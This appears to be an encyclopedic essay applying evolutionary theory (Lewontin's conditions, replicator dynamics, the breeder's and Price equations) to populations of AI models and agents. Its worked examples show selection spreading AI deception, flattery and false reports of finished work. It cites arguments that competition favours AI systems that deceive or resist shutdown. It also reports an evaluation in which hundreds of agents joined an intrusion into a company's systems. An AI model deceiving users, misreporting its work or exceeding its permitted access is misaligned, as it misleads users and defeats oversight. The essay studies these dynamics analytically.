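# Selection among AI systems and whether it makes their populations converge on particular traits

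## What a population of AI systems is and when it can evolve

Selection among AI systems is the change in the makeup of a set of systems that occurs when people or other programs copy some kinds of system more than others. Biologists have studied the same process in plants and animals since Darwin, and almost from the start a few writers have asked whether it could also act on machines. The question has become more practical now that developers produce AI models in families, build each new model partly from earlier ones, and run thousands of copies at once.

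Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a language model, a program that produces text. The versions differ slightly in their training, and so in their behaviour. When they do not know an answer, some invent one 2 per cent of the time and others 15 per cent, with an average of 8 per cent. The developer tests all twenty, releases the version that scores best, deletes the rest, and starts the next twenty from the one it released. If that version invents answers 3 per cent of the time and its successors resemble it, the next batch will average about 3 per cent. None of the original twenty changed its behaviour between the end of training and its release or deletion. The average fell because the whole next batch descended from one version with a below-average rate.

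### What counts as a population

A population is a set of AI systems in which the relative numbers of distinguishable types, called variants, can change. A trait is a measurable property that can differ between variants, such as how often a system invents answers. Selection is change in the population that occurs because people or programs copy variants with different traits at different rates.

A variant's fitness is the rate at which others copy it or give it further use and computing power. A model that spreads because it flatters its users is fit in this sense, which implies no praise. Fitness is a rate because a count of offspring can miss differences in how fast variants spread. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, type A every day and type B every second day. Every individual of either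 type leaves two offspring, but A grows by a factor of 2 a day and B by a factor of about 1.4, so A soon makes up most of the population. A line of models renewed every three months has the same kind of advantage over one renewed every year, provided that each renewal adds as many copies.

A lineage is a system together with everything that people or programs later copy, train or design from it. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) treated the ability to evolve as a property of lineages, because no individual organism can evolve.

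Several populations can exist inside one company, nested in each other. Base models are the large general models that developers train from raw data. Fine-tuned versions are base models trained a little further for a particular purpose. Running agents are copies of a model working on tasks, each with its own instructions (its prompt) and perhaps its own stored notes from earlier work (its memory). Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. They use this example to show how many members of one lineage a single failure could affect, since such agents may share weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model behaves), training infrastructure and computing resources.

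Any claim that AI systems are evolving needs to specify the level it applies to, such as base models or agents. Suppose that all 10,000 agents ran on one model. They would be a population of one base model, with no variation to select from, but also a population of 10,000 agents that could differ in prompt and memory. If the company took the prompts and notes of the hundred agents that had made the most progress and gave them to all the others, the population of agents would have evolved even though the model's weights stayed the same. If it instead kept the prompts and switched to a newer model, every agent might behave differently without any selection among agents.

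Selection at one level can also work against selection at another. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles multiply at the expense of normal ones inside the cell, while cells that end up with only the abnormal kind die. The two pressures balance, so both kinds persist. Something similar could happen in a firm that copies the prompts of whichever agents report the best results. Agents that exaggerate would spread inside the firm, but the product that depends on them would lose customers to a rival's.

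### Lewontin's three conditions

The first page of Lewontin's paper reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from each other (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal copying). Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (inheritance). Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while all three conditions hold.

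Godfrey-Smith corrects the condition on inheritance by requiring only that the trait, not fitness, pass from parent to offspring. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. He also applies the conditions to one trait at a time, which is important for AI because a population can meet them for programming skill but not for honesty.

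Variation is the easiest of the three to find. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects it to last because private users, companies and armed forces want different things from AI and will adapt it to their needs. But the trait at issue has to vary. If all twenty versions in the developer's batch refuse to help with a forgery equally often, choosing among them can't change the refusal rate. Engineers introduce many of the differences on purpose, but these still count as variation. Godfrey-Smith allows for variation directed towards what works, though he adds that selection may then explain less of the outcome.

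Inheritance is more doubtful. It is exact when someone copies a model's weights and usually close when someone fine-tunes them, but it is looser between successive base models that a developer trains from scratch. Godfrey-Smith's test is whether parent and offspring are more similar than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Hendrycks argues that even models trained from scratch meet the condition, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, but he takes any similarity between one generation and the next to be enough, which is too weak a test. Rival developers draw on much of the same public text, so for some traits a new model may be about as close to a competitor's last model as to its own predecessor. Models would then resemble each other in those traits, but the traits would not be heritable in the sense that selection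 needs. Researchers would have to measure each trait to find out how common this is.

Running agents can behave very differently in the same test, but those differences may not be inherited. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents differed only because of accidents in that run, the difference ended with the run. An agent's conduct becomes heritable when its prompt, its memory or a record of its work goes into a later system.

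Unequal copying is common among commercial AI systems. Lo and Zhao describe lineages competing for computing power, capital and attention, and developers keep some models in service for years while withdrawing others within months. This condition, too, has to hold for the trait in question. A developer that releases the version with the best score on a programming test selects for honesty only if the more honest versions in the batch tend to score higher. Even if they don't, the next generation will inherit the winner's degree of honesty. With a single winner, honesty can change a lot by chance, and the next round may reverse the change.

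So today's AI systems clearly meet the conditions for evolution for some traits at some levels, especially among fine-tuned versions and agents whose prompts people reuse. Successive base models plausibly meet them too, but this is less certain.

The list does not include scarcity, which people often associate with natural selection. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds, even when they have more broth than they can use. Similarly, one AI variant can become more common than another even when there are enough chips for both.

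Evolution by selection also doesn't require any wish to reproduce, since it can occur among molecules, which have no wishes. Lewontin reports experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it, and added an RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the enzyme copied certain mutants faster than the original, so they came to predominate. In the presence of a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the substance was present. Hendrycks applies this point to AI, as do Lo and Zhao: a system whose behaviour leads people to copy it becomes more common whether or not it has anything resembling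 an aim.

Deletion without copying is a borderline case. If the developer deletes nineteen versions and then stops, the average rate of invented answers falls from 8 per cent to 3, but nothing has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling, and largely agrees with those who regard it as one part of evolution by natural selection but not enough by itself. Thomas, Hamant, Lecointre and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, defend a separate description for systems such as tumours and microbial communities, which can persist or disappear without clear reproduction or lineages at the level being studied. Some AI systems fit that description better than Darwin's. If a hospital keeps running a model for ten years while suppliers withdraw its competitors, the model has persisted, but its traits will not be passed on unless someone builds a successor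 from it.

### Who does the copying

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and decide which systems reproduce. In the "ecosystem" scenario, systems compete in an open environment and spread by their own success, without anyone choosing which ones reproduce.

Farmer and Belin had already described a small computer example of each. Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs" are branching line drawings that a program generates from a few numerical "genes". A person picks the drawings they like, the program makes slightly altered copies, and after a few rounds the drawings resemble living things. In a simulation named VENUS, short programs mutate and compete for a computer's memory, and nobody picks the winners. Simple self-copying programs emerged from a partly random starting state.

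Godfrey-Smith does not regard the distinction between natural and artificial selection as theoretically important, and Lewontin's conditions apply to both, since a breeder's choice is one more cause of unequal copying. Who controls copying does affect which traits spread. At present people hold most of that control because they decide which systems to fund and deploy, though people who choose a product are not always choosing the traits that come with it.

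### Four senses of convergence

Convergence means growing likeness, and writers on AI use the word for at least four different things.

In a *takeover*, one variant's share of the population rises towards 100 per cent. This happened in the test tubes when a faster-copying RNA displaced the original.

In a *narrowing*, many variants survive, but the average of some trait moves and its spread shrinks. For example, a developer that keeps the best five of twenty versions in each round might start with versions whose refusal rates range from 1 to 20 per cent and end with versions whose rates are all between 3 and 5 per cent, with no single version in the majority.

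By convergence, biologists usually mean *parallel evolution*, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same trait, such as eyes or camouflage. Hendrycks speculates that AI lineages could likewise evolve to be useful, to merely seem useful, or to behave in ways that make them hard to switch off.

In *imitation*, systems become alike because one copies features or behaviour from another. In Hendrycks's history of web browsers, for example, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which it built on the same underlying technology as its competitor Chrome. AI agents that read each other's messages could become alike much faster, without anyone removing or replacing any of them, although one could say that the behaviours themselves had undergone selection.

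Parallel evolution and imitation are easy to confuse from outside. If the models of five companies all begin to flatter their users, the cause may be that users everywhere reward flattery (parallel evolution), or that four of the companies trained on the output of the fifth (imitation). With parallel evolution, a change at one company would leave the other four as they were, whereas with imitation, a change at the fifth company might spread to the rest. Telling the two apart requires knowing the models' ancestry, which companies seldom publish in full.

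Meeting Lewontin's conditions does not guarantee any of the four. The mould with two kinds of particle is under strong selection and stays mixed.

### The idea since 1863

The idea that machines might evolve is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed by The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He treated the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and observed that machines depended entirely on people to reproduce. Farmer and Belin expected that dependence to be temporary. They wrote that engineers already modify the "genome" of a car when they redraw its blueprints, and that in time the products might modify their own. They thought economic incentives made artificial life unavoidable, and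 expected it within fifty to a hundred years. The present debate dates from 2023, when Hendrycks argued that competition would favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) with an account of what natural selection can and cannot explain about advanced AI. Müller and colleagues renewed the warning in 2026, while Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), accepted that selection works as well in computers as in living things but still rejected the alarm. Both sides agree that selection can act on software, but the three conditions alone do not establish whether a given population of AI systems converges, or on which traits.

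## How selection changes the frequency of a trait

Selection changes a population faster when some members are copied much more often than others and when the copies reliably inherit the trait. Biologists worked out the arithmetic for genes, but it also applies to anything that people or programs copy, including AI models and prompts.

### The replicator rule

The basic calculation, which biologists call the replicator rule, takes one line:

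new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and 10 of them have a prompt that makes them report their progress very confidently. Managers like these reports, so each night the company replaces all its agents, making two copies of each confident agent and one of each other agent, then scales the total back to 1,000. The confident agents have a fitness of 2 and the rest have a fitness of 1, so mean fitness on the first day is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.01. After one night, the share of confident agents is 0.01 × 2 ÷ 1.01, or 1.98 per cent. It reaches 14 per cent after four nights, 56 per cent after seven, 91 per cent after ten and 99.4 per cent after fourteen.

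The pattern is easier to see in the odds, meaning the number of agents with the prompt divided by the number without it. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double each generation, becoming 2 to 99, then 4 to 99, then 8 to 99. The LibreTexts chapter *One-Locus Models of Selection* shows that each generation multiplies the odds by the same factor, the fitness of one type divided by the fitness of the other. A rise from a 1 per cent share to a 99 per cent share takes the odds from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. The number of generations needed is therefore log 9,801 divided by the log of the fitness ratio, rounded up.

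| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | At one generation a day | At one every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 97 | 14 weeks | 24 years |
| Twofold | 14 | 2 weeks | 3½ years |
| Tenfold | 4 | 4 days | 1 year |
| Only bearers of the trait are copied | 1 | 1 day | 3 months |

Only the ratio of the fitnesses affects the result. If a boom in demand leads the company to make ten times as many copies of every agent, the shares change just as they would have without the boom. Rapid growth in the number of AI systems is therefore not evidence of selection among them.

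A favoured variant is rare for most of its rise. Barton (2016) gives the example of a gene that starts at one copy in 100,000 with a 1 per cent advantage. It takes more than a thousand generations to become common enough to notice, but the period in which both types are common lasts only about a hundred. With a twofold advantage, a prompt that starts in one agent in a million takes 14 generations to pass 1 per cent and ten more to pass 90 per cent. Someone who occasionally sampled a few dozen agents could easily miss the prompt until it was about to take over.

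Takeovers this fast occur in nature. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a relative of HIV and treated with an antiviral drug from the twelfth week. A resistance mutation was undetectable in week 13, reached about 65 per cent of the virus population by week 16 and replaced the original by week 20. Assuming one generation a day and a single mutant among 150,000 viruses soon after treatment started, the mutant must have multiplied about 1.6 times as fast as the original.

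The rule describes the average outcome in a large population, so it doesn't account for the risk that a variant with only one or two copies disappears by chance. It also doesn't specify what determines a variant's fitness, which can depend on which other variants are present. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applied the rule to three types of agent, all running on the language model Kimi-K2. The researchers told one type simply to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the third to deceive where that helped. The agents wrote programs to play games against each other and could read their opponents' earlier programs. The researchers used the average payoffs from each pairing to calculate each type's fitness, then calculated how the three types' shares of the population would change.

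In a game about collecting coins, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from any starting mixture. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, and the starting shares determined which emerged. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner projected these results from ten runs per pairing and did not copy or delete any agents. But the results show that a different one of the three prompts can spread when the task changes.

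### What a generation is for an AI system

A generation is one round of copying, and its length depends on the population. For running agents it might be a day, the time between redistributions of prompts, while for base models it is usually months. When shares change continuously, as when a company moves computing power between live models, any fixed interval can serve as a generation if fitness is measured over the same interval.

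*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines fitness for systems that design their own successors. In each generation, every program has a fixed amount of time to propose a successor, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its descendants.

Shorter generations speed up selection in calendar time but make it less accurate. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, points out that animal breeders who wait longer before choosing parents can choose more accurately, because they can see how an animal's relatives and offspring turn out. Similarly, an AI developer who chooses a model after a week of tests can fit in more rounds of selection per year than one who waits for six months of customer use, but each choice will depend more on luck.

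### Traits that vary by degree

Most traits that people care about in AI systems, such as programming skill or the rate of invented answers, vary by degree. For these, breeders use an equation that links the change they impose on one generation to the change in the next:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the individuals the breeder keeps minus that of the whole population. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the chosen parents' advantage that reappears in their offspring, so if h² is 0, R is 0 however strictly the breeder selects.

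For AI systems, h² can be less than 1 because the selected versions scored well partly by luck, or because further training altered the trait. Developers can reduce the effect of luck by testing each version several times. Plant breeders similarly grow copies of one plant in several fields. Walsh uses a broader measure of heritability for clones, which inherit their parent's whole combination of genes, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

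*The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, another LibreTexts chapter, gives a real example. In 1897, plant breeders in Illinois started with corn that averaged 4.78 per cent oil. They bred from 24 plants that averaged 5.2 per cent, and the offspring averaged 5.1 per cent. The selected parents were therefore 0.42 percentage points above the original average (S) and their offspring were 0.32 above it (R), which gives a heritability of about 0.76. A developer with records of two generations of models could calculate the heritability of honesty in the same way.

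To compare the severity of selection on different traits, breeders divide S by the trait's standard deviation, a measure of its spread, to get the selection intensity, i. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, Walsh gives an intensity of 0.798 when the breeder keeps the top half, 1.755 for the top tenth and 2.665 for the top hundredth.

Suppose a developer has a large batch of fine-tuned models whose scores on a programming test average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and h² is 0.5. If the developer keeps the top tenth, the kept models will average 60 + 1.755 × 10, or about 77.6. S is 17.6 points and R is half of that, so the next generation will average about 68.8. The next generation would average only 64 if the developer kept the top half, and 73.3 if the developer kept the top hundredth.

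Keeping one model in a hundred instead of one in two leaves one-fiftieth as many survivors but only slightly more than triples the response to selection. If heritability and spread stayed the same, four rounds of keeping the top half would add about 16 points, more than a single round of keeping the top hundredth.

These intensities assume that the breeder keeps many individuals (Walsh 2013), whereas AI developers often keep only one model. The best of twenty models is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the average of 2.06 for the top 5 per cent of a very large batch.

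The breeder's equation also connects to the replicator rule. Kimura and Crow (1978), in *Effect of overall phenotypic selection on genetic change at individual loci*, calculated the advantage a single gene has when breeders select on a graded trait it affects. Applied to the programming test, their formula implies that a feature that adds one point (a tenth of a standard deviation) to a model's score has an advantage of about 18 per cent when the developer keeps the top tenth. If models inherited the feature perfectly, it would need roughly fifty generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent. A feature that adds ten points would spread in a few rounds. Selection that discards nine models out of ten can therefore be fairly weak for any one of the many features that contribute to the score.

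### Fisher's theorem

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher asked in 1930 how fast selection raises fitness itself. For separate generations with exact copying, the answer is:

rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If half of a company's agents have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 2, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so mean fitness should rise by 0.25 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.17. Under the replicator rule, the shares become one third and two thirds, which gives the same rise, to a mean of about 1.67.

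Mean fitness can't fall under these conditions, because a variance can't be negative. But a rise in mean fitness doesn't guarantee progress. In the company with the confident agents, mean fitness rises from 1.01 to almost 2, though the work may get no better.

The theorem's conditions are also demanding. Each variant's fitness has to stay the same as the population changes. That condition fails if managers tire of confident reports once every agent writes them. LibreTexts adds that biologists still argue about how broadly the theorem holds and what Fisher meant by it.

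The theorem also requires that offspring have the same fitness as their parents, which Harris considers unrealistic for AI systems that design their successors. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, whereas a single redesign could produce a system that barely resembles its parent. His simplest counterexample is a lineage in which each program designs only one kind of successor, each less fit than the last. Mean fitness then falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there is never more than one variant to select from.

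Harris proves that mean fitness does approach the highest reachable level if fitness also has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever reproduces itself. A developer that keeps the old version running whenever it releases a new one does something similar, because a bad redesign then can't replace a good parent. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of different lineages, so it is better read as a proof that fitness need not rise than as a forecast.

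### How selection uses up variation

Fisher's formula also implies that selection slows as the fittest variant takes over, because the variance in fitness shrinks. Once every member of the population is the same, selection has no further effect. If models are copied exactly, selection alone can raise mean fitness only to that of the best model present at the start.

Selection can quickly reduce the variation in a graded trait. If the developer in the programming example keeps the top tenth of models, the variance of the remaining scores is only about 17 per cent of the original, and the standard deviation falls from 10 points to about 4. If the test were perfectly accurate and the next generation consisted of exact copies, a second equally strict round would raise the average score much less than the first.

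By repeatedly selecting for high oil content, corn breeders in Illinois raised it in one line from 4.7 per cent in 1896 to 22.1 per cent in 2004, far outside the range of the original plants. This was possible because many genes affect oil content and each plant carries only some of the versions that raise it. Sexual reproduction shuffles these versions into new combinations, so the offspring of selected plants still vary a good deal. Change slowed much sooner in the line bred for low oil, because oil content can't fall below zero.

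Walsh notes that breeders who select among clones get a larger response in a single generation but leave much less variation for later ones. Choosing how many parents to keep involves a similar trade-off. Hill and Rasbash, in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, explain that choosing only a few extreme individuals increases the response in the short term and reduces it in the long term. A developer who starts every batch from the single best model takes both trade-offs to the extreme. This brings the quickest gain, but all further progress depends on new differences introduced by the next round of training.

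AI developers can introduce such differences at any time, with new data, new training methods or new prompts, so a stall may not last. But the new variation may not include the trait an observer is worried about, or may introduce it for the first time. This makes long forecasts unreliable. Even for plants and animals, Walsh (2016) warns in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* that measurements of the starting population predict the response to selection fairly well for a few generations but have essentially no predictive power over the long term.

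### Traits that are carried along

People who copy an AI system copy all of its traits, including those they never looked at. If a trait tends to occur together with the one they select, it will change too. Biologists call this a correlated response. Real (2023), in *Chapter 9, Population Genetics by Graham Coop*, gives the breeder's equation for two traits, and if selection acts directly only on trait 1, it reduces to:

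R₂ = C₁₂ × S₁ ÷ V₁

R₂ is the response in trait 2, S₁ is the selection differential of trait 1, and V₁ is the variance of trait 1 (the square of its standard deviation). C₁₂ is the inherited covariance, which measures how much the heritable parts of the two traits vary together. It is positive if systems high in one trait tend to be high in the other, and negative if they tend to be low in the other.

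The numbers in this example are invented. The developer from the programming example keeps the top tenth of its models by programming score and doesn't select for false claims, so S₁ is 17.6 and V₁ is 100. On average, the models falsely claim to have finished their work in 8 per cent of tasks. If the inherited covariance between programming score and false claims is 8, then R₂ is 8 × 17.6 ÷ 100, or 1.4 percentage points. That covariance would be a correlation of 0.4 if both traits had a heritability of 0.5 and the rate of false claims had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The next generation will make false claims in about 9.4 per cent of tasks, and after five rounds the rate will be about 15 per cent if the covariance and the spread of scores stay the same.

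With a covariance of −8, the same selection would reduce false claims by 1.4 points per round. Mathematically, there is no reason to expect a harmful correlation more often than a helpful one, so anyone who predicts that selection for capability will spread deception has to show that the two are positively correlated among the systems in question. The developer can also select against false claims directly. In the full equation, the response in trait 2 is the sum of the response due to its correlation with trait 1 and the response due to selection on trait 2 itself. Discarding models that make false claims could therefore cancel the increase caused by a positive correlation, though programming skill would be somewhat lower as a result.

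A correlation between two traits in test results is not enough to show that selecting for one will change the other, because only the inherited part of the correlation carries over to later models. Orive (2018) stresses this point for animals and plants. Suppose a developer gives some models more time per task during testing. Those models might both score higher and make fewer false claims, but their successors will inherit neither advantage if every model gets the same time in the next round.

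Two traits can be inherited together because they have a common cause. Lynch and Walsh (1998) observe that a single gene almost always influences several traits. A single part of an AI system's training could do the same, for example if rewards for finishing tasks quickly improved programming scores and also encouraged false claims. Traits can also be inherited together by coincidence. If a developer copies only the system that programs best in a batch, the copies also inherit that system's level of honesty, whatever it happens to be. Exact copying preserves such coincidental correlations, which sexual reproduction would gradually break up.

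Developers could compare generations to tell whether a correlation between traits is inherited or results from how the systems were tested. If parents with high programming scores have successors that make more false claims, even when different people test the two generations under different conditions, the correlation is probably inherited.

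## Trait change in one model and trait change in a population

The average of a trait in a population of AI systems can change through sorting or transformation. In sorting, the relative numbers of the variants change while each variant stays the same, as when the average height of a school class rises because two short children leave. In transformation, the variants themselves change, as when every child in the class grows. Selection works by sorting, whereas a developer who retrains a model transforms it. People who test one model at a time will notice a transformation but can miss sorting completely.

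### One average, two causes

Suppose four models, A to D, each handle a quarter of the work in some industry. In tests they deceive their users in 5, 10, 15 and 50 per cent of tasks, a mean of 20 per cent. Over the next year many customers move to D, which ends up with half the work. The mean, weighted by use, rises to 30.5 per cent.

Suppose a second industry starts with the same four models. The shares stay equal, but every developer retrains its model on flawed data and makes it 10.5 points worse. The mean again rises to 30.5 per cent.

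| Model | Deception rate at the start | Share of work at the start | First industry: share after customers move | Second industry: deception rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 10% | 15.5% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 20% | 20.5% |
| C | 15% | 25% | 20% | 25.5% |
| D | 50% | 25% | 50% | 60.5% |

A customer with a randomly chosen task is equally likely to encounter deception in either industry, but an inspector who tests the models will get different results. In the second industry, every model deceives more often than it did the year before. In the first, the inspector again finds deception rates of 5, 10, 15 and 50 per cent, and their unweighted average is still 20 per cent. The inspector can detect the rise in the first industry's overall rate only by also knowing how much work each model does.

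The remedies differ too. In the first industry, going back to last year's versions would change nothing, because they are the same as this year's. Withdrawing D would lower the mean to 11 per cent if its customers spread over the other three models in proportion to their current shares. Retraining D to deceive in only 10 per cent of tasks would lower the mean to 10.5 per cent. But neither step removes whatever attracted customers to D. If they came because D claims success when it has failed, they may move to another model that does the same.

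In the second industry, undoing the retraining would return the mean to 20 per cent. Withdrawing D would bring it to 20.5 per cent, close to the original mean, but A, B and C would each still be 10.5 points worse than before the retraining.

Sorting and transformation can also work against each other. If every developer in the first industry had cut its model's deception rate by 5 percentage points while the customers moved, the four rates would be 0, 5, 10 and 45 per cent, and the mean would be 25.5 per cent. Deception across the industry would have risen by more than a quarter that year, even though every developer could truthfully report an improvement.

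### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two kinds of change exactly. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let q be a variant's share of the population before the change and z its trait value, here its rate of deception. Let q′ and z′ be the same quantities afterwards. The mean is the sum, over all variants, of share times trait value, so:

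change in mean = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

The symbol Σ means "add up over all variants". The next step is to add and subtract Σ q′z, which is the mean the population would have if the shares had changed but the variants had not. Rearranging gives the Price equation:

change in mean = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′(z′ − z)

The first sum is the selection term, which measures the effect of changes in shares with each variant's trait held at its old value. The second is the transmission term, which measures the effect of changes in the variants themselves. For the industry whose customers moved, the selection term is −0.15 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 + 0.25 × 50, or 10.5 points, and the transmission term is zero. For the industry that retrained its models, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is 10.5 points. When customers moved and every model improved by 5 points, the selection term is 10.5 and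 the transmission term is −5, for a total rise of 5.5 points.

The transmission term weights each model's change by its new share, so a change in a popular model counts for more. If only D had improved, by 10 points, that improvement would have lowered the mean by 5 points, because D's final share is one half. Using its original share of one quarter would give a drop of only 2.5 points.

Biologists usually write the selection term as a covariance:

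selection term = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ mean fitness

Each model's fitness is its new share divided by its old one, which gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 2, with a mean of 1. Multiplying each model's distance from the mean fitness by its distance from the mean deception rate gives 9, 2, 1 and 30. The covariance is the average of these products, 10.5. If the covariance is zero, as it always is when the variants do not differ in the trait, the average rate of deception stays the same however many customers switch models.

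Both older formulas for selection are special cases of the Price equation. In the Illinois corn, the selection term was 0.42 percentage points and the transmission term was −0.10, because that much of the parents' advantage did not reappear in their offspring. Harris shows that the equation becomes Fisher's theorem if the trait is fitness itself and the transmission term is zero.

#### What the equation requires

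Frank stresses that q′ in the equation is the share of the later population that descends from a variant, whatever those descendants are now like. If a developer retrains D until it behaves exactly like A, the retrained model still counts as D's descendant, and its improvement goes into the transmission term. A model made by merging two others counts partly as a descendant of each. A new model that isn't derived from any earlier one has no place in the calculation, so an analyst would have to deal with it separately.

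To apply the equation to real AI models, a researcher would therefore need each model's share of use at two dates, test results from both dates, and a record of which model came from which. The fitnesses could then be calculated from the data rather than assumed.

Some biologists doubt that the result is useful. Frank reports that Nowak and Highfield called the equation a mathematical tautology, and that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you win by scoring one goal more than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, because it expresses one quantity in two equivalent ways, but he thinks the second way is often more useful. He also accepts that it doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. In the example, the equation attributes the whole rise to sorting but doesn't show why customers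 preferred D, so it can't be used to predict whether they will continue to.

The division into two terms also depends on what counts as a member of the population. Suppose an AI product sends each task to one of two models, one that deceives in 10 per cent of tasks and another that deceives in 30 per cent. If the company raises the second model's share of tasks from 50 to 80 per cent, the product's overall rate of deception rises from 20 to 26 per cent. This rise belongs to the transmission term if the population consists of rival products, because the product itself has changed, but it is the result of sorting if the population consists of models, because neither model has changed. Frank explains that the equation can be applied again within its own transmission term, so an analyst can divide up the change at each level in turn.

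### Gradient training and selection

Developers transform their models mainly through gradient training. They first define a loss, a number that is high when the model performs badly. For each of the model's weights, a program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

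new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step, and the program repeats the calculation many times.

Gradient training uses much more information than selection does. Each step of gradient training on a model with a billion weights uses a billion numbers, one for each weight. A developer who selects among finished models has one score for each model, or perhaps only its sales, and cannot tell which weights were responsible. Selection therefore needs many more trials for the same improvement.

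Selection can act on outcomes for which nobody could calculate a gradient. No formula connects a model's weights to whether a hospital renews its contract for the model, but the renewal still affects which models remain in use. Reinforcement learning, a form of gradient training, can handle some of these outcomes. The training program samples many answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. This works when a program can score thousands of answers, but hardly works when the score is a yearly contract renewal.

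Selection, unlike gradient training, needs several models that differ in the relevant trait, and without new variation it can't take the population beyond the best of them. Gradient training can produce behaviour that no earlier model had, but because it moves in small steps, it can get stuck where every small step makes the loss worse. A new variant can differ from its parent by any amount, and can even have an architecture that no adjustment of the parent's weights could produce.

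In practice, developers produce each model by gradient training and then choose which of the results to release, so a trait can spread through that choice even if the training did nothing to encourage it. If users like flattery and a developer releases the version that users rate highest, the next generation may flatter more, and an auditor who examined only the training data and the loss would not find the reason.

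#### Where the two coincide

Under certain conditions, a simple form of selection changes a model in the same way as gradient training. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a procedure that starts with one neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models. At each step, the procedure adds a small random number to each weight. If the loss has not risen, it replaces the original network with the altered one; otherwise it discards the alteration and tries again. Each step therefore selects between two variants, a parent and its mutant.

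Although the procedure never calculates a gradient, Whitelam and colleagues proved that when the random changes are very small, the weights move on average in the direction gradient training would take them, with random noise added. This happens because a small random change lowers the loss only if it points at least partly downhill. Over many runs, the sideways parts of the accepted changes cancel out and the downhill parts add up.

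In this strict version, the average step size does not depend on how steep the slope is. A looser version sometimes accepts a change that raises the loss, with a probability that falls as the increase grows. Its average movement exactly matches ordinary gradient training with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of the random changes and β measures how strictly the procedure rejects those that raise the loss.

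The researchers checked the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. In a small network with 90 weights, single runs of the random procedure fluctuated around the path of gradient training, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights and biases, the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient training produced.

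The match breaks down as the random changes get larger. With moderately large changes the network still learns, but by a different path, and with very large ones it fails to learn in a reasonable time. Whitelam and colleagues note that their proof covers a single network at a time, and that more complicated evolutionary methods do not correspond to simple gradient training. The proof therefore does not apply to a market in which companies replace whole models with very different ones. But it does show that the end result may not reveal which process produced it. An investigator who finds that a model has become more deceptive would need the record of how its developer made it to tell which process was responsible.

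### Spread by communication

Agents can also change each other's behaviour by communicating. Their weights stay the same, but each agent's memory stores what others have written, which affects what the agent does next. If every agent counts as a separate variant, these changes belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. Unlike changes from retraining, they depend on which other agents are present, so testing an agent alone may not reproduce them.

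Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this process with a naming game. In populations of 24 agents, all running on the same language model, they repeatedly paired two agents at random. Each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five rounds in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

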